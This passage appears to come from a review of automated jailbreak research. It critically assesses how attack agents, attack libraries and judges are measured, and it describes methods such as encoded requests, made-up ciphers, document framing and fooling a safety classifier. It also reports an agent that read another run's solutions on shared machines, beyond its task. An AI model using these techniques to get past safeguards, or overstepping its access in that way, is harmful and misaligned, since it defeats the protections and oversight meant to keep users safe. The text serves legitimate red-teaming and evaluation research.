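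Even a correctly judged success may not be repeatable. Gautam and colleagues took prompts that had already succeeded against two of OpenAI's models and sent them again. About 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. They attribute this to randomness in how the targets generate text, although some of the original successes may also have been judging errors. But the overall success rates varied by less than two percentage points between runs.

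### Goals that are not clearly harmful

The measured success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly forbidden requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some were ordinary questions, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a violation of OpenAI's policy. A test with many requests like these will show high success rates even against a model that refuses everything it should.

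Timm and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having outside specialists review 180 technical goals and revising those that had an innocent use. The specialists still disagreed about some of the goals in chemistry and explosives, but every target model refused nearly all of these when the team sent them without an attack. That makes it much more likely that a later success was due to the attack.

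Some goals in the Llama Scout run are harder to classify. One answer that got the maximum score was a software engineer job description that used gendered language. Dheekonda and colleagues rated it as high severity, and it counts as one success, the same as a working piece of ransomware.

### Protected and unprotected targets

Companies often put safeguards around a model, so an attack's success rate in a test may not match its success rate against the finished product. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, measured the effect of the simplest safeguard, a prompt that instructs the model to refuse common kinds of harmful request. They used GALA, an earlier attack method that works over several turns of conversation, to set a baseline for their own attack agent, which plans ahead and reuses tactics.

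The protective prompt cut the average share of goals on which GALA succeeded from 89.6% to 60.8%. These averages match the results for the eight open-weight targets on JailbreakBench's 100 goals. The rate fell from 85% to 39% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 93% to 73% on Phi-3.5-mini. On OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the only proprietary target, it fell from 79% to 55%.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that tests without protection greatly overestimate how vulnerable models are in real use. That is a fair conclusion for a product whose users can't remove the safeguards. However, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the protective prompt, so the unprotected rate applies to them. The researchers did not test guardrails, which companies may also use, so the protected rate may still be too high for some commercial products.

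An attack counted as successful only if the judge found a severe violation at some point in the conversation. The check of the judge's accuracy, however, grouped mild and severe violations together and measured how well the judge separated them from harmless answers. The judge wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless samples and missed about 15% of the violations, but these figures don't show how well it distinguished severe violations from mild ones.

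A longer conversation also gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. Each attack could last up to eight turns. If the judge wrongly flagged 12% of harmless turns, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.88⁸ = 64% of harmless eight-turn conversations. The real figure is probably much lower, because the 12% includes answers wrongly flagged as mild violations and because errors in the same conversation are likely to be related. Rahman and colleagues put the margin for judge error at about 2.5 percentage points. The 29-point fall under protection is far larger, and the same judge scored both conditions.

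### Why a test needs harmless requests

Rahman and colleagues judged their protective prompt by how much it reduced successful attacks. A prompt that made the target models refuse every message would have reduced successful attacks to zero, but it would have made the models useless. A test has to include harmless requests and report how many the target refuses, so that readers can tell protection from indiscriminate refusal.

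In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on four small open-weight models. They sent the models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, each in plain text and in an encoded form that replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The encoded requests came in a template with a note about the encoding and an instruction to work with the text. They then calculated the "harm gap", the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones.

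| Model | Plain, harmful refused | Plain, harmless refused | Encoded, harmful refused | Encoded, harmless refused | Harm gap when encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all encoded requests, harmful or not, while Qwen2.5-7B still answered most of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful encoded requests would rank Llama as the safest of the four models, with Qwen a little behind. Encoding the requests makes Mistral appear much safer, but it also makes Mistral refuse most of the harmless ones.

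Zhang and colleagues also put the plain requests inside the template without encoding them. Llama then refused 83% of the harmless requests, up from 10%, so the template caused most of its extra refusals. The template had little effect on Qwen, which refused more harmless requests only when the letters changed.

Including harmless requests in a test can also show progress that harmful requests alone would not. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from three stages of its training. Between the first and last stages, the refusal rate for harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance, while the rate for harmless encoded requests fell from 79% to 48%. The model had become better at telling the two apart, but a test with only harmful requests would have shown either no change or a slight decline in safety.

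The results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the comparison of all four uses only one encoding. In a second encoding, Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero. Mistral refused every request in that encoding, harmful or harmless, because it could not read any of them. Zhang and colleagues object to scoring a model that recognizes harm and a model that rejects the whole format as equally safe. They take no position on whether a model should refuse encoded text, which few ordinary users send.

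Harmless requests are also a good test of the judge, since any jailbreak it flags on them must be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, and it flagged a jailbreak in 61% to 70% of the answers to harmless plain requests. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it reported was almost exactly the share of requests that the target had not refused, so it was detecting non-refusal rather than harm. The researchers decided not to publish any attack success rates based on this judge.

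Llama-3.1-8B, which refused almost every encoded request in this test, also had the largest fall in attack success on JailbreakBench under Rahman and colleagues' protective prompt. Part of that fall may come from better recognition of harmful requests, and part from the model refusing more requests of every kind. Sending the protected model harmless requests would show how much each contributed.

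## Experiments that change the attack library

To measure how much of an agent's success comes from its attack library, researchers have to change the library and nothing else. Even a perfect judge can't substitute for that comparison, and few experiments come close to making it.

### Attacks built from parts

The idea of building jailbreaks from reusable parts is about as old as attack agents. h4rm3l (Doumbouya et al., 2024) is a small programming language for attacks. Each program chains several basic operators, and a synthesizer writes new programs. AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu et al., 2024) stores its library as descriptions in ordinary language. When an attack succeeds, a model summarizes the strategy, and the system retrieves suitable summaries for later goals.

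Xiong, Chen and Ho (2025) relied on people to write the library in *CoP* (Composition of Principles). The library has only seven entries, each a one-sentence instruction, or principle, such as to expand a prompt, shorten it, rephrase it or change its tone. For each goal, the attacker model first writes a jailbreak without using the library. The researchers added this step because the model sometimes refused to work on the bare request. If that jailbreak fails, the model picks one or more principles, applies them all at once to the best prompt so far, and tries again, usually up to ten times. A judge scores each answer and checks that the prompt still asks for the same thing.

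CoP succeeded on 71% to 77% of 400 goals against six open-weight models, compared with 35% to 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo. On GPT-4 Turbo the two were almost level, at 88.75% and 88.5%. But these results can't show what the seven principles contributed, because Xiong and colleagues never changed the list. When they replaced the attacker model, Grok-2, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, CoP's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 77% to 67.5%.

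The query counts suggest that many successes didn't need the principles. Successful attacks on GPT-4 Turbo took 1.51 queries on average. If the count follows the published algorithm, the first query is the attacker model's own jailbreak, written before it applies any principle. Attacks that succeeded later took at least two queries, so at least 49% of the successes came on the first query. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average was 1.36, so the share was at least 64%.

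Xiong and colleagues also counted which principles appeared in successful attacks. "Expand" on its own was the most common, at 12%, and "shorten" was absent from the ten most common combinations. They conclude that safety training is weaker against padded requests than against condensed ones. But they don't report how often the agent tried each combination and failed, so the ranking may only show which principles Grok-2 picks most often.

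### An agent that rewrites its attack program

Gautam and colleagues ran the clearest test of what an agent gains from being able to extend a library. In their system, AutoRISE, a coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) edits a program that generates jailbreaks. The program contains the attack techniques, the proportions in which to use them, and the code that selects a technique and a category of harm for each attempt. In each cycle the agent reads the latest results and the judges' comments, guesses why some attacks failed, and edits the program. The harness then runs the new version for five minutes and gives it a score:

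S = 0.60r + 0.10d + 0.10n + 0.10c + 0.10t.

Here r is the attack success rate by attempt, and d measures how much the prompts differ from one another in meaning. The novelty term, n, is the share of prompts that don't closely resemble any from the previous three cycles. The share of the eight harm categories with at least three successes is c, and the share of target models with at least one success is t. If the score is higher than the previous cycle's, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the earlier version.

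The experiment had three arms, which differed in what the agent could edit. In the first, it could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. In the second, it could also reword the existing text and add techniques to the library, written as instructions for the model that generates the prompts. In the third, it could rewrite any part of the program. All three arms started from the same nine techniques and ran for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1.

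| What the agent could change | Mean ASR by attempt, cycles 18–30 | Highest ASR in one cycle | Mean score, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 46% | 55% | 0.56 |
| Numbers, library entries and wording | 64% | 83% | 0.62 |
| The whole program | 79% | 85% | 0.72 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that the freedom to write code caused the gains. The late averages fit that conclusion, but the peaks do not, since the library arm's best cycle was only two points below the unrestricted arm's best.

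The success rate from a single cycle is unreliable. In the numbers-only arm, the agent ran out of useful changes by cycle 17 and ran the same program for the remaining 13 cycles. The success rate still ranged from 36% to 55%, so the arm's peak was just its luckiest cycle. The starting program's score also varied, from 17% to 21% to 30% in the first cycles of the three arms, before any edits. This variation affects the search too, because a useless edit can beat the previous score by chance and a good edit can score below it.

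Averages over 13 cycles are much steadier, and noise between cycles can't explain a 15-point gap. But Gautam and colleagues report only one run of each arm. (The three runs in their main results are repeat tests of finished prompts.) An agent's early choices shape everything it tries later, so a second run of the library arm might have ended well above or below 64%. The experiment also had only one target, and the researchers say they don't know whether the advantage would grow or shrink against a better-defended model.

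### What else differed between the arms

The unrestricted agent did write new kinds of attack. It built eight functions that assemble prompts from interchangeable parts. Each function combines two or more of the starting techniques and presents the request as a different type of professional document. One function mixes the opening of one document type with the body of another, so N types give N(N − 1) mixtures. The best of the eight succeeded in every attempt in one cycle, and its success rate stayed at 80% or above until the end of the run.

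However, the agent based some of its attacks on knowledge from AutoRISE runs that preceded the 30 cycles. In cycle 2 it added five combinations based on that knowledge, along with other changes, and its success rate rose from 21% to 50%. The instructions for the numbers-only arm also allowed the agent to use that knowledge, but an agent that can't write new attacks has little use for it.

The unrestricted agent could also change which goals it attempted, and how many. It made fewer attempts in harm categories where it was doing badly. It also shortened its cycles after noticing that prompts late in a cycle succeeded about half the time, compared with more than 90% for the first 24. Both changes can raise the success rate per attempt without improving any attack. The library agent wasn't allowed to adjust the mix of categories, so the two arms attacked different mixes of goals. Gautam and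 colleagues don't give results for a fixed set of goals, which would show how much of the 15-point gap comes from this difference.

The scoring formula may have held back the library arm too. Between cycles 11 and 15, the arm's novelty fell from 0.675 to 0.233, which lowered its score by 0.044, as much as a drop of seven percentage points in the success rate would have. The agent added new techniques to regain novelty, but each one helped for only a cycle or two. An agent rewarded only for success could have kept using its best techniques.

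The arm's largest improvement came when the agent rewrote the general instructions to the prompt-writing model and described the kinds of request that GPT-4.1 was prone to answer, rather than from a new library entry. The success rate rose from 50% to 60%, and the share of harm categories covered rose from 12.5% to 75%. The agent added seven techniques in all, but the diversity of its prompts stayed near 0.40 however many it had.

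In two longer runs without restrictions, the starting library was enough against some models but not others. Against four moderately defended models, three of the nine original techniques produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original techniques worked in only 1% to 2% of attempts, and two techniques the agent added produced 97% of the successes. One of the added techniques teaches the target a made-up cipher inside the prompt. Huang and colleagues had published that idea in 2024, so the agent may have reproduced it rather than invented it.

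Gautam and colleagues built a set of 200 prompts from the successful ones in each run. On five models not used in the search, 40% of the prompts in the easier run's set succeeded, 17 percentage points more than in the best of eight comparison sets. One of the five was GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model used in the search. Without it, the lead shrinks to 8.5 points (28% against 19.5%). The comparison also put AutoDAN-Turbo at a disadvantage by giving it two rounds per goal instead of the 150 in its original setup.

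### Turning published attacks into programs that evolve

In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with a far larger library of 47 published jailbreak methods, including PAIR, TAP, Crescendo, h4rm3l and AutoDAN-Turbo, which they turned into programs with a common interface. Each program, or skill, takes a goal and a target and carries out the whole attack, including any search or multi-turn conversation. A coding agent running Kimi K3 then developed new skills by revising each of the 47, combining pairs, and writing others with no assigned starting point.

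To choose pairs, RedDarwin looks at how well a skill's offspring have done, not at how well the skill itself does. For each skill i it keeps a probability distribution,

θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + Σ R(c), 1 + Σ (1 − R(c))),

where R(c) is the success rate of offspring c and the sums run over all of the skill's offspring. A skill with no offspring has Beta(1, 1), which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and has a mean of 0.5. A skill with two offspring that succeed 90% and 70% of the time has Beta(2.6, 1.4), with a mean of 0.65. RedDarwin samples parents from these distributions, which favors those with strong offspring but still gives untried skills a chance.

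After each test, the agent reads the full transcript of the target's responses, edits the skill and tests it again. To join the library, a finished revision must beat the original, a combination must beat the skills it combines, and a new attack must beat related skills. The agent developed 72 candidates, and 65 qualified. Candidates took an average of about seven hours and 156 language model calls each.

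All this development used 50 goals and four target models. On those goals, revision raised the average success rate of the 47 attacks from 18.8% to 47.3%, and 44 of the 47 improved. Each of the 15 combinations scored, on average, 10.7 percentage points higher than the better of the two attacks it combined. The ten new attacks averaged 83.2%.

These figures overstate how well the attacks would do elsewhere, because the agent chose its edits using the same goals and models. Suppose the agent tries ten versions of an attack, all with a true success rate of 50%. Each test produces 200 answers (50 goals on four models), so the measured rates will typically miss the true one by about 3.5 points. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 55% on average. Someone who keeps that version and reports its score will therefore claim a gain of about five points, even though the version is no better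 than the others.

Ma and colleagues included the three revisions that scored below their originals in the 47.3%, so they did not make this worse by leaving out failures. Chance alone could not produce a rise of 28.5 points. The bigger concern is that the edits may exploit peculiarities of the 50 goals or the four models, which only a test on other goals and models can reveal.

The results also differ greatly between the four models, which the average doesn't show. According to the published results for each skill, revision raised the mean success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna, the best defended of the four, from about 5% to about 13%. Only five of the 47 revised attacks succeeded against it on at least half of the goals.

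### New goals and new models

For the held-out test, Ma and colleagues froze the library and switched to 50 goals from another benchmark. They selected the attacks with the highest development scores: five originals, five revisions, three combinations and three new attacks. They ran each attack with fixed settings on the four development models and three others (GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiniMax M3). Across all seven models, the evolved attacks succeeded on 76.3% of goals and the originals on 38.5%.

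| Attacks | Development goals, development models | New goals, development models | New goals, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best originals | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Eleven top evolved attacks | 91.8% | 85.0% | 64.6% |

The evolved attacks fell about seven points when they were tried on new goals. The original attacks fell 11, although nobody had tuned them on the old goals, so there is little sign that the evolved attacks depended on particular goals. On new models, the evolved attacks dropped another 20 points and the originals fewer than two, so much of what the agent learned was specific to the four models it had practiced on. The evolved attacks were still 27 points ahead of the originals.

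That lead applies only to the strongest attacks. Ma and colleagues did not run the other revised attacks on new goals, so there is no held-out figure to compare with the 47.3%. The two groups also contain mostly different attacks. Only Puzzler appears in both original and revised form, and its success rate across the seven models rose from 26.9% to 70.0%.

In another test, coding agents could choose any skill, modify it and write their own code, but could query the target model only ten times per goal. With the RedDarwin library, an agent running Kimi K3 succeeded on 100% of 50 goals against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the first two models, its success rate after one query was higher than that of TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or a rival skill library after ten. The limit applied only to calls to the target, so the systems could make different numbers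 of calls to other models while preparing their attacks. They also differed in more than their libraries.

### Taking the library away

Ma and colleagues isolated the library's contribution in a smaller experiment with 20 goals and one target, Gemini 3.8 Flash. They gave the agent running Kimi K3 no library, the 47 original skills, or the original skills plus the evolved ones. A second agent, running Grok 4.6, had either no library or the full one. The table shows the share of goals achieved within ten queries. The Wilson intervals show the range of true success rates that would fit such a small sample.

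| Agent | Library | Goals achieved | ASR by goal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | none | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Kimi K3 | originals | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Kimi K3 | originals and evolved | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| Grok 4.6 | none | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
| Grok 4.6 | originals and evolved | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |

The full library almost certainly helped Kimi K3. If it made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 5 and 15 goals would arise about 0.4% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The smaller gains, from no library to the originals and from the originals to the full library, are much less certain. Chance would produce a gap as large as either one about 19% of the time. For Grok's improvement, the figure is 33%. These calculations treat each row as a separate sample. If every condition used the same 20 goals, comparing results goal by goal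 might be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report them that way. A study would need about 58 goals per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 75%.

Kimi K3 wrote the evolved skills, so they may suit its way of working better than Grok's, which would help explain why it gained more. An agent also has to choose well among its skills. On the first query, Kimi K3 achieved four of the 20 goals with no library and two with the original skills. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that a library helps immediately.

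*Claudini* (2026) reports a similar test for white-box attacks, in which the agents write search algorithms instead of jailbreaks. Like GCG, these algorithms look for a string of tokens that forces a particular output. In the main experiment, that output was a random sequence of ten tokens, so that no trick of wording could help. The measure was the loss, which GCG also minimizes and which falls toward zero as the target sequence becomes more likely.

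One group of agents received the code and past results of 33 published methods, while the other received only GCG. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with GCG alone. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 with GCG alone. The researchers conclude that current agents benefit strongly from a curated collection of earlier methods.

The difference is large, but the test did not remove all knowledge of the missing methods. The agents still had internet access, and Opus found another published method online and used it. GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude run was using the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them, so the researchers had to rewind the run. With GCG as its only supplied method, Opus still did better than the best published method at default settings, which had a loss of 3.78. The comparison therefore measures the value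 of supplying working code and results, and probably understates it because of the agent's existing knowledge.

A low loss on the development targets also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In another experiment in *Claudini*, the agents tried to make OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model that screens messages for harm, label harmful requests as safe. The best published method had a development loss of 0.02 and succeeded on 48% of 40 new requests. An algorithm written by Claude had a higher loss, 0.13, but succeeded on 80%. The researchers ran this search twice, and the two runs produced very different algorithms with success rates of 75% and 80%. This is better evidence of a repeatable gain than the single runs in AutoRISE. The researchers did not measure how removing the library would affect the success rate.

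### Size, quality, variety and recombination

The strongest evidence is that the quality of the individual attacks matters. The top evolved attacks in RedDarwin beat the best originals on new goals and new models, with fixed settings and no agent to choose among them. Nobody has shown that a larger library helps by itself. RedDarwin's full library was both larger and better than the original, and RedDarwin did not test the evolved attacks alone or a larger library of the same quality. In AutoRISE, extra library entries soon stopped making the prompts more diverse.

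A varied attack library helps when the target model changes. One of RedDarwin's new attacks succeeded on 96.5% of the development goals but on only 12% of the new goals when the target was Gemini 3.8 Flash. On that model, LASH, an original attack that had not been revised, reached 80% and beat nine of the 11 evolved attacks. An agent that always used the best single attack would have averaged 78% on the three new models. Choosing the best of the 11 for each model would have raised the average to 91%. That 13-point gain is an upper limit because it assumes the agent already knows which attack works best on each model.

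A long list of attacks can be less varied than it looks. Ma and colleagues broke the 65 evolved skills down into 364 mechanisms, or small working parts. Of these, 340 occur in only one skill, but one method of hiding text from the target occurs in 35. Training a model to recognize that method might weaken more than half of the skills.

Recombination is the best-documented way of producing strong attacks, and it can even make use of weak ones. One of RedDarwin's combinations scored 24 points below its better parent, so it did not qualify for the library. The agent later combined part of it with h4rm3l, and the result succeeded on every development goal and on 87.4% of new goals. In *Claudini*, Claude merged two algorithms, with losses of 0.54 and 9.11, then tuned the result until its loss was 0.12. A conventional optimization program that only tuned published methods did much worse. It tried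 100 settings for each of 25 methods, and the lowest loss was 1.70.

*Claudini* found few new ideas in the agents' algorithms, most of which combined and adjusted published methods. The earlier work is therefore essential, at least for current agents. This also suggests that the attacks in a library matter more as material for new algorithms than as finished attacks to choose from.

RedDarwin's results don't prove that combining attacks is better than improving them one at a time. Its three best combinations averaged 85% in the held-out test, compared with 73% for its five best revisions, but the combinations had received more work because they started from attacks the agent had already revised. In a side study, Ma and colleagues put four attacks through three further rounds of revision, and three of the four improved beyond their first revised version. Results also depended on which attacks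 were combined. The seven of 15 combinations that used h4rm3l averaged 95% on the development goals, compared with 74% for the other eight. A fair comparison would give revision and combination the same starting attacks and the same number of tests.

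## Experiments that change the agent

Two agents with the same attack library can get very different results. One may make better use of the target's replies, remember more, choose attacks better or run on a stronger model. To measure the effect of any one of these advantages, researchers have to hold the others fixed, along with the attack library and the query budget.

### Building on the target's replies

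In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, an attack agent that it had trained mainly to find prompt injections. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also tested the agent's harness separately, using an attacker model without that training. The attacker was an internal OpenAI helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. The target was a model from the GPT-5 series. In each task, a high-priority message gave the target a rule, such as never to reveal a PIN. The attacker had to write a lower-priority message that made the target break the rule, much as in the "marigold" example.

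In one version of the test, the attacker made N independent attempts. In the other, it could call the target N times in a row and learn from each call. The attacker wrote a message to a file, the harness inserted the message into the target's conversation, and the attacker received the target's response and feedback from judge models. It could then edit the file and try again.

Both versions succeeded on more tasks when given more attempts. But for the same number of calls to the target, the attacker that built on earlier replies succeeded on a larger share of tasks, and its lead grew with the number of calls.

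A simple calculation shows why the lead would grow. If every independent attempt has the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 40% chance in ten. If the attacker learns from each failure, and its chance of success rises by two percentage points every time, those figures become 12% and 78%.

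Independent attempts also help little when the attacker's usual approach almost never works, while a reply from the target can point to a different approach. In one attack, GPT-Red used the target's replies to find a four-digit PIN, asking questions that narrowed down the possibilities. If each answer halves the remaining possibilities, finding one PIN among 10,000 takes at most 14 questions, while independent random guessing would take 10,000 guesses on average.

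The query budgets were equal, so this experiment separates the effect of building on earlier attempts from the effect of making more of them. It doesn't show which kind of feedback mattered, because the harness can return the target's full response, the judges' comments and the target's token probabilities. The attacker could also see its own earlier messages, which would help it avoid repeating itself even if it learned nothing from the replies. A third version, in which the attacker saw its own messages but no replies, would have shown how much seeing them helped.

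The tasks also involved getting the target to break rules, not to answer harmful requests, so the advantage may be larger or smaller for jailbreaks. But a program can check whether the target broke such a rule, which avoids most of the problems with judges.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on tasks that required hiding an injection in material an AI agent would read. It did much better when it could test injections on the target before submitting one. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts, since the model without access to the target had to submit an untested attack.

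### Planning, memory and second chances

Rahman and colleagues tried to improve on GALA, the multi-turn attack they used as a baseline, by giving the attacker better notes. Their agent, ATTCK-R, keeps a "belief state", a structured summary that the attacker model updates after every turn. It records how far the conversation has progressed, how often the target has refused, how cooperative it seems, which tactics the attacker has tried, and what information is still missing. In the "marigold" example, the notes after three turns might record one refusal, the discovery that the secret word is a flower, and a plan to ask about gardens next.

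The agent also keeps a store of tactics across goals. Each entry has a name, a definition and an example. After a success, a model searches the conversation for a reusable pattern and adds it if the store has nothing similar. The store also records which tactics suit which kinds of goal, and which have failed.

The last component, traceback, deals with failed conversations. GALA starts again from scratch, but ATTCK-R looks for an earlier turn from which to continue. Rahman and colleagues write the choice as

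t* = arg max ρᵢ, subject to rᵢ ≥ ε,

where ρᵢ is the progress made by turn i, rᵢ is the target's cooperativeness at that point, and ε is a minimum level. In other words, the agent should return to the turn where it had made the most progress with a target that was still willing to talk. The program doesn't calculate this. A language model reads the conversation, picks a turn and explains what went wrong afterward.

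It is unclear how much of the old conversation is kept for a retry. The paper's pseudocode empties the conversation history before every retry, and in the paper's worked example the second attempt opens with a new first message. If the actual program does the same, the agent carries over a diagnosis and a plan, but the target doesn't continue from the earlier turn.

Rahman and colleagues tested the components on eight open-weight targets with a protective prompt, and averaged the results over three attacker models.

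| System | ASR by goal | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| GALA | 60.8% | 0.461 |
| ATTCK-R's planning and belief state only | 63.8% | – |
| Full ATTCK-R | 70.6% | 0.494 |

Planning with a belief state added three percentage points to the success rate, and traceback and the store of tactics together added another 6.8. When the researchers added these last two to GALA separately, the store raised the success rate more than traceback did, but traceback improved speed more.

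The overall improvement looks consistent. ATTCK-R beat GALA on all eight targets and on GPT-5.5, by 6 to 13 points on JailbreakBench. The gain from planning is less certain, because it is barely larger than the 2.5-point margin the researchers allow for judging errors, and they did not measure how much results vary between runs.

Both systems were limited to eight turns per conversation and three tries per goal, but ATTCK-R used about 53,200 tokens per conversation, 66% more than GALA's 32,000. With the same number of tokens, GALA could have made five tries per goal instead of three. If its tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, its 60.8% success rate in three tries would imply about 27% per try and 79% in five. The 79% estimate is too high, because if GALA has failed at a goal three times, the next two tries will probably fail too. But extra tries might have closed much of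 the ten-point gap, and only a comparison with equal token budgets could rule that out.

The agent built up its store while working through the same benchmark the researchers used to measure its success. The researchers had supplied six of the eight tactics that appeared most often in the final stores, and the agent had added the other two. Part of the benefit attributed to memory may therefore come from starting with a good library.

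### Remembering which attacks work

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two agents. One reads research papers, turns promising methods into code and tests them before adding them to an attack library. The other uses memory to choose attacks from the library and applies them to each goal, often one on top of another.

The second agent's memory holds earlier goals and the attacks used on them, along with the success rate, cost and number of uses of each attack and combination. For a new goal, the agent looks up what worked on similar earlier ones. It also tracks what it has already tried on the current goal.

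Zhou and colleagues then kept the library and changed only how the agent chose from it, with GPT-4o as the target. The call counts below include every call to a language model, not just calls to the target.

| How the attacks were chosen | ASR by goal | Model calls per goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent, with memory | 69% | 16 |
| By the agent, without memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

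This is fairly direct evidence that selection matters. The versions without memory made more calls and still did worse, so the number of attempts can't explain the result. The differences are also too large to be chance variation across the 240 goals, although one good or bad run could still have affected them.

Random choice was an unusually weak baseline, however. PAIR, one of the attacks in the library, succeeded on 53% of goals against GPT-4o when Zhou and colleagues ran it by itself. Always using PAIR would have beaten both the random version and the agent without memory. Random selection may have done so badly because attacks applied on top of one another can garble a request. The full agent succeeded on 69% of goals, so its real advantage is probably closer to its 16-point lead over PAIR than to its 57-point lead over random choice.

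Another result suggests that the agent didn't need to choose separately for each goal. Zhou and colleagues took the ten best combinations from the agent's memory and ran each on all the goals, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target. The best one combined a well-known hand-written jailbreak with an attack that disguises words as ASCII art. It succeeded on 83% of goals, compared with 82% for the whole agent. Picking the best of ten results inflates the 83% slightly, but the agent's main contribution here seems to have been finding one good combination.

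Selection also appears to have mattered more than the additions to the library. When the agent could use only the original human-designed attacks, its success rate on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 75%. The selection experiment used a different target, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable.

### What "20% higher" and "46% lower" mean

In the NeurIPS version of their abstract, Zhou and colleagues report "20% higher attack success rates" on Llama-3.1-70B and 46% less computation, but they don't name the method they compared against. The full results on Llama-3.1-70B help identify it.

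| Method | ASR by goal | Model calls per goal | Calls made beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | about 60,000 |
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | – |
| TAP | 60% | 762 | – |

The 46% is a relative reduction and matches the comparison with PAIR (1 − 14/26 = 46%). The 20% could be a difference in percentage points or a relative one. AutoRedTeamer led PAIR by 22 percentage points, and it led AutoDAN-Turbo by 15 percentage points, or 22% in relative terms (82/67 = 1.22).

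Neither figure describes AutoRedTeamer's performance in general. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 69% of goals, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 76%. Its efficiency advantage over PAIR also does not extend to running time. On Llama-3.1-70B, AutoRedTeamer took 4 hours and 25 minutes, while PAIR took 1 hour and 36 minutes.

### Learned and random combinations

With a large enough library, an agent will never try most combinations of requests and tactics, so it can't keep a useful success rate for each one. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, by Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026), uses about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics collected for an earlier project, WildTeaming. Choosing one request and two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible combinations. WildTeaming picks combinations at random. Zymet and colleagues replaced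 the random choice with a small neural network that learns from the results.

Their method is a contextual bandit, which repeatedly chooses among options and uses the outcomes to predict how similar options will do. In each trial the program draws 500 random combinations. It represents each one as a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings have similar values, so a success with one combination raises the predictions for others like it. For each combination k, the network estimates an expected reward μₖ and an uncertainty σₖ, and the program draws a score from a normal distribution:

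r̂ₖ ~ N(μₖ, σₖ²).

It chooses the combination with the highest score. As in RedDarwin, the random draw favors strong options but still gives uncertain ones a chance. An attacker model turns the chosen combination into a message, the target replies, and the judge's verdict updates the network.

The researchers compared random choice with two versions of the network, one that tended to explore and one that tended to use what it had already learned. Each made 10,000 attempts per target.

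| Target | Measure | Random | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ASR by attempt | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | Different requests answered | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | ASR by attempt | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3-70B | Different requests answered | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | ASR by attempt | 18% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Different requests answered | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

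The exploiting version succeeded two to five times as often as random choice. With 10,000 attempts in each condition, chance variation between attempts can't explain differences this large. But the network chose the harmful requests as well as the tactics, so it could raise its success rate by picking requests that the target was already likely to answer.

The counts of different requests suggest that the exploiting version often succeeded repeatedly on the same request. On Llama-3-70B, it had about five times as many successes as random choice but broke only 22% more requests, averaging more than four successes for each request it broke. On the other two targets, it broke only about 8% more requests than random choice. The exploring version had fewer successes in total but broke 25% to 53% more requests. The number of different requests broken is probably the better measure for someone looking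 for weaknesses.

Zymet and colleagues also noticed that the exploiting version concentrated on certain kinds of request but kept using a wide range of tactics. They suggest that the targets' defenses covered particular subjects more than particular tactics. If so, much of what this version learned was which requests were more likely to work.

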